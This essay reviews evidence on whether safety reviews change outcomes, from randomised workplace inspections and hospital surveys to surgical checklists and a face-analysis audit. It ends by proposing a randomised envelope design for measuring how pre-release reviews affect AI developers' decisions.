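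The experiment followed one round of projects, so it can't show whether the threat would keep working once officials had seen how rarely an audit led to prosecution. Hut-Mossel, Ahaus and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding how and why audits work*, reviewed 85 papers on hospital audits and concluded that audits imposed from outside have less effect on improvement over time. Practitioners they consulted put the slowdown at about three years. A result from an audit's first year is therefore probably a poor guide to its effect in the tenth, though this doesn't mean the earlier gains disappear.

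### Inspections at workplaces and hospitals

Safety inspectors often visit a workplace because it has just had an unusually high number of injuries. Injuries usually fall after such a spike even without an inspection, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the inspection's effect. California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem between 1996 and 2006 by randomly selecting some firms in dangerous industries for inspection.

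*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that had not been inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, with a 95% interval from about 2% to nearly 18%. The cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales.

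Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee why his team's study of safety inspections did not use the injury logs that employers keep. Inspectors often order firms to keep better records, so an inspection can raise a firm's recorded injuries even if its workers are safer. Very large factories reported more than twice as many injuries after regulators fined a few of them for poor records in the late 1980s. The researchers used insurance claims instead. Anyone comparing places with and without a safety review needs a measure like this, which the review doesn't directly affect.

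Levine called the study a randomised controlled trial, the "gold standard", but the US Department of Labor reviewed the paper and rated its causal evidence as moderate. The inspecting agency had picked firms at random, but the researchers didn't have its list, so they chose comparison firms themselves, matching on industry, region and size. Some of those firms may have been on the list but not inspected because an inspector decided to skip them. The two groups had similar injury trends beforehand, so the result is probably at least partly due to the inspections.

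Levine said the fall in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the team studied. He also said the method could not measure how the threat of inspection affected other workplaces. The comparison firms presumably knew they might be inspected too, and any precautions they took for that reason would make the measured effect smaller. The 9.4% is therefore the effect of a visit beyond any effect of the threat.

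The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects each one without warning every 18 to 36 months. In *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) studied patients at 1,984 hospitals who were covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. They compared about 245,000 admissions in inspection weeks with 1.46 million in the three weeks before and after. Hospitals don't choose the inspection week, so the two groups of patients should be alike, and their recorded characteristics were similar.

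Of the patients admitted during an inspection, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of other patients. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.22. That is roughly one fewer death for every 830 admissions, or about 290 fewer over the five years studied. At major teaching hospitals, the adjusted difference was larger, at 0.38 percentage points.

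Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in infections or the other safety measures they examined. Miller writes in *Under Scrutiny*, Harvard Medical School's account of the study, that the researchers suspect staff were simply more vigilant while being watched. Miller also reports that the improvement disappeared soon after the inspectors left. Nobody knows exactly what staff did differently.

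If vigilance is the explanation, the improvement could have occurred even if the inspectors had written nothing down, so it is weak evidence of whether hospitals repair the faults inspectors report. The study also can't show the overall effect of accreditation, because any lasting improvement would be present in both the inspection weeks and the weeks around them, and would cancel out of the comparison.

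Studies of accreditation as a whole mostly have weaker designs. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review of published research, includes 24 studies of patients' health, of which 15 found a benefit and five found none. Several show fewer deaths at hospitals that comply better with accreditation standards. But well-run hospitals would probably comply better and have fewer deaths even if accreditation had no effect.

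### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist is a short safety review with 19 items. A team carries it out before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room, confirming details such as the patient's identity, the planned procedure and whether the patient has had antibiotics. A wrong answer can stop the operation.

Eight hospitals in eight cities, from Toronto to Ifakara in Tanzania, introduced a surgical safety checklist in 2007 and 2008. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) reported that complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% and deaths in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8%. The researchers only compared patients before and after the checklist was introduced, though people sometimes call the study a trial. Britain's National Health Service began a national checklist programme within weeks of the paper's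 publication.

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compares three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted the checklist with three months after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals: complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
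| Eight hospitals: deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Ontario: complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Ontario: deaths | 0.71% | 0.65% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. Hospitals there reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, so the checklist may still have had some effect. But the study covered more than 200,000 operations, enough to rule out anything close to the halving that the eight hospitals reported.

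One explanation, which Harvard patient safety expert Lucian Leape believed, is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* takes its title from his editorial. A nurse working in the same room often decided whether the team had completed the list. Colorado's hospitals had also reported that checklists were standard practice. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) used trained observers to record 854 operations at ten of these hospitals and found that teams often did not fully comply.

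Ontario may also have introduced the checklist badly. It did not require team training, whereas most other studies with large effects used extensive training or a much longer checklist. Surgeons may have complied grudgingly because the checklist was imposed on them. Some critics thought three months was too short to see a benefit, but Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer and shorter periods.

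Or the original result may have overstated the checklist's benefit. Urbach and colleagues, replying to their critics in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), point out that earlier research had judged far fewer than half of surgical deaths preventable even with perfect care. Many items on the list had been standard practice in North America for years. The staff at the eight hospitals also knew that researchers were watching, which may have improved their work, as seems to have happened in American hospitals during inspections.

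Selective publication may have made checklists look more effective than they are. When thousands of hospitals adopt a checklist, some will improve by chance, and those hospitals are the most likely to publish their results. In Ontario, six of 101 hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting a checklist, and three had significantly more. We would expect about five significant changes by chance alone.

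The two studies also looked at different patients. In about 60% of the Ontario operations, the patient went home the same day, and complications in Ontario were already much rarer. Some of that difference may be due to Ontario's use of administrative records, which can miss complications.

Doctors who had led the checklist's introduction in Toronto wrote in a Longwoods article that they were "troubled by the methodology" of the Ontario study. Urbach and colleagues replied that they had used the same method as the studies that found large benefits. That is a fair answer to anyone who trusted the 2009 result, but it also means neither study is strong evidence of what the checklist caused.

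Comparing operations with and without a completed checklist doesn't help much. At one Dutch hospital, the odds of death fell sharply for patients whose teams completed the checklist and rose by more than half for those whose teams skipped it. Skipping a new checklist shouldn't make an operation more dangerous than it was before the checklist was introduced. More likely, teams skipped it in emergencies, when patients were already at greater risk.

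Randomised studies avoid this if they keep every patient in the analysis. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies, describes two randomised trials. A stepped-wedge trial of 4,475 operations at two Norwegian hospitals found fewer complications with the checklist. But the researchers left out 25.6% of the operations in the checklist group because teams hadn't followed the checklist, and this may have removed some of the riskiest patients. A trial of 700 patients in India found fewer deaths and wound problems but no change in the overall rate of complications. The same surgical teams may have treated both groups and carried habits from one to the other.

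Results from Scotland are more encouraging. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports a study of more than five million hospital admissions there, in which the checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative fall in surgical deaths. Patients who didn't have surgery showed no similar improvement, so better hospital care in general is a less likely cause. However, Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety programme, and the study can't separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the programme.

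The checklist can probably prevent some complications, though fewer than the 2009 figures suggest. Ontario's reported completion rate didn't show whether the checklist was preventing any there. If Ontario's teams merely ticked the boxes, the problem was policy–practice decoupling, and observers in the operating room could have found it. If the teams did the checks and patients were no safer, the problem was means–ends decoupling, and better compliance wouldn't have helped. Urbach and colleagues had no observations from inside the operating rooms, so they couldn't tell which of these had happened.

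### Modest gains from feedback, and panels that disagree

There are many more randomised trials of a related practice, audit and feedback, in which somebody measures how often doctors or nurses follow recommended practice and shows them the result, usually beside a target. Cochrane's 2025 review covers 292 studies. The share of patients who received the recommended care rose by about six percentage points on average, but the median improvement was under three, because a few large successes pulled up the average. These trials mostly measured what clinicians did rather than what happened to patients. Still, the typical measured gain from this kind of checking is small, which an assessor should bear in mind when told that a review transformed an organisation.

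A review can also change decisions simply because of who sat on the panel. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent 882 submitted papers to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on 23% of them. Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

Those two figures imply that each committee accepted a little under a quarter of the papers. Two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35% of them, so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. Conference reviewers rank papers for limited places, and it is harder to agree on a ranking than on whether an alarm sounds. But if a safety panel were this inconsistent, a launch that one panel stopped might easily have gone ahead under another. A company could have a second panel judge some of the same cases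 to check whether its panel's decisions depend on the system rather than on the members' tastes.

Agreement isn't proof of accuracy, of course. Two panels that approve everything agree every time.

### Face-analysis products after a public audit

*Actionable Auditing*, a 2019 paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, was an early study that followed up on a public audit of AI products by comparing companies that had been audited with companies that had not. The audit, *Gender Shades*, was published in 2018 and tested how well products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ identified people's gender from photographs. All three made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

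All three companies had released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini tested them on the same photographs and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was about 31% and Kairos's was about 23%, while Microsoft's had dropped from about 21% to under 2%.

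The comparison suggests that being named made a difference. But nobody tested the Amazon and Kairos products at the time of the first audit, so we can't tell how much they improved without being named. The named companies may also have been more willing or able to fix their products. A company that knows which photographs the auditors use can also improve on those without improving as much on others.

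The audit is now old. It tested products that sorted faces into two categories and had already been released, so it doesn't show whether a review before release changes what a developer does with a general-purpose model. The later work described above, such as the search for bias audits under New York's hiring law, counts what companies published and has no comparison group. The release decisions of 2025 and 2026 also lack a comparison group.

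### Why one developer can't randomise its releases

The obvious experiment would be to toss a coin before each release and review only half of them. Suppose a developer holds back 5% of releases without a review and would hold back 15% with one. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be these two rates. The number of releases needed in each group is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}.$$

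The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is. With these rates,

$$n \approx \frac{7.84 \times (0.0475 + 0.1275)}{0.01} \approx 137,$$

and a slightly more exact formula gives about 140. The developer would need some 280 releases. At ten major releases a year, the experiment would take 28 years, and by then its models, staff and rules would have changed many times over.

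Eight developers working together could finish the comparison in three and a half years, if they agreed on what counts as a release and a hold. They would still have to release powerful models to the public without any review. The people deciding on those releases would also know that nobody had reviewed the models, and might be more careful than usual, which would hide part of the review's effect.

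### A study that one developer could run

The developer can learn more by randomising when the decision owner sees each finding. A single release may produce a dozen findings, and delaying the less serious ones by a few days does little harm. Nobody has tested the following plan.

1. Before the review, the decision owner writes down the provisional decision, the terms of release and every repair already planned. An outside body keeps the record sealed.
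2. Two panels examine the same version of the model separately. Neither sees the provisional decision.
3. A coordinator combines their findings and groups together any that share a cause. Anything that could lead to serious harm goes to the owner at once and takes no further part in the experiment.
4. For each remaining group of findings, a coin toss decides whether it goes into a first or a second envelope.
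5. The owner reads the first envelope and, within ten days, lists the repairs to make.
6. The owner then opens the second envelope and makes the final decision. The developer releases nothing before this.

The findings in the second envelope show what would have happened without a report. Staff will repair some of those faults anyway, because they noticed them or had already planned the work. Suppose that over eight releases the owner orders repairs for 24 of 40 groups in the first envelope, and for 12 of 40 in the second before opening it. The reports then account for a difference of 30 percentage points. By the sample-size formula, detecting a change from 30% to 60% requires about 39 groups in each envelope, so 80 in total would be just enough. Detecting a change from 30% to 50% would require about 180 in total.

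Grouping by cause matters because an engineer who repairs one fault may fix a related one by accident. If the two were in different envelopes, the report would seem less effective than it was.

Comparing the two panels' findings also gives a rough estimate of how many problems both missed. Suppose one panel reports 12 problems, the other reports 10, and six are the same. The second panel found half of the first one's problems, so if the panels searched independently, it probably found about half of all the problems. That suggests 20 in total, of which the panels found 16 and missed four. The real total is probably higher, because reviewers tend to notice the same things, as they did in the BMJ experiment.

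Serious findings can't go through the coin toss, so the developer has to rely on the sealed provisional decision for those. The developer can compare how often the owner changes course after serious findings and after clean reviews, as with the holds at the North and South committees. An outside event can still make it unclear whether the review changed the decision, as the Hugging Face break-in did with OpenAI's August slowdown, so the record should note anything else the owner learned in the meantime.

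None of this captures the anticipatory effect, because everyone on the project knows the panels are coming. The developer could measure that effect separately on small internal tools and minor updates, using Olken's idea. It would give every product the same full review, but tell half the teams about it at the start and the others only on the day. If the teams with early notice arrive with fewer faults, the expectation of review caused the difference. If they have only tidier documents, the expectation improved the paperwork without reducing faults.

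### The ethics of holding a review back

Nobody knows whether a review works before a fair comparison, so it is too early to call withholding it indefensible. An organisation that reviews everything in an untested way may be exposing people to danger while assuring them that they are safe. Ontario's hospitals adopted the checklist within about two years, and the province lost the chance to find out what effect it had. Urbach and colleagues argue that safety measures should be evaluated as rigorously as any other kind of healthcare.

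A lottery is easiest to justify when there are too few reviewers to cover every case. California's inspectors could not have visited every dangerous workplace, and choosing some at random was no less fair than any other method. Olken's comparison villages had the same small chance of an audit as before. A staggered introduction is also easier to justify, because some have to go first and everyone eventually gets the review.

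Whether patients must consent is a harder question. The regional ethics committee treated the Norwegian checklist trial as an improvement to the service, so the researchers needed neither ethical approval nor patients' consent. *Developing a framework for the ethical design and conduct of pragmatic trials* asks whether such trials should count as research. If they do, hospital managers may prefer to introduce changes without studying them, because that requires no permission.

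An unreviewed AI model could harm people who have never used it and had no chance to object, which is a good reason not to randomise reviews of whole releases. Delaying minor findings by ten days, before anything is public, is much easier to defend. The coordinator must still be able to open the second envelope early, because a fault that looked minor may turn out to matter when combined with another.

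### How a recorded intention can change the decision

Asking the owner for a provisional decision may affect the final one. An owner who has written down "release on 3 March" may defend that choice when the findings arrive, which would make the review seem less influential than it normally is. Alternatively, an owner who has written down which results would stop the release may find it harder to dismiss those results later. That would be welcome, but the comparison would attribute the whole effect to the reviewers when part of it came from writing the results down.

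An owner who wants the review to look influential can also manipulate the record by writing "undecided", or by promising a wider release than anyone intended and then scaling it back.

Keeping the record sealed reduces the pressure to appear consistent, because colleagues don't know what the owner wrote. Asking for probabilities also helps. An owner who gives a 70% chance of releasing as planned has less to defend than one who has said yes. The developer can also check over several releases whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

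The developer could also ask several informed employees who have no say in the decision to predict what the owner will do. Their predictions can't commit the owner to anything, and it would be harder for the owner to manipulate all of them. Minor updates involve enough decisions that the developer could toss a coin each time to choose whether the owner records an intention. If final decisions are similar with and without a recorded intention, the recording probably isn't distorting them.
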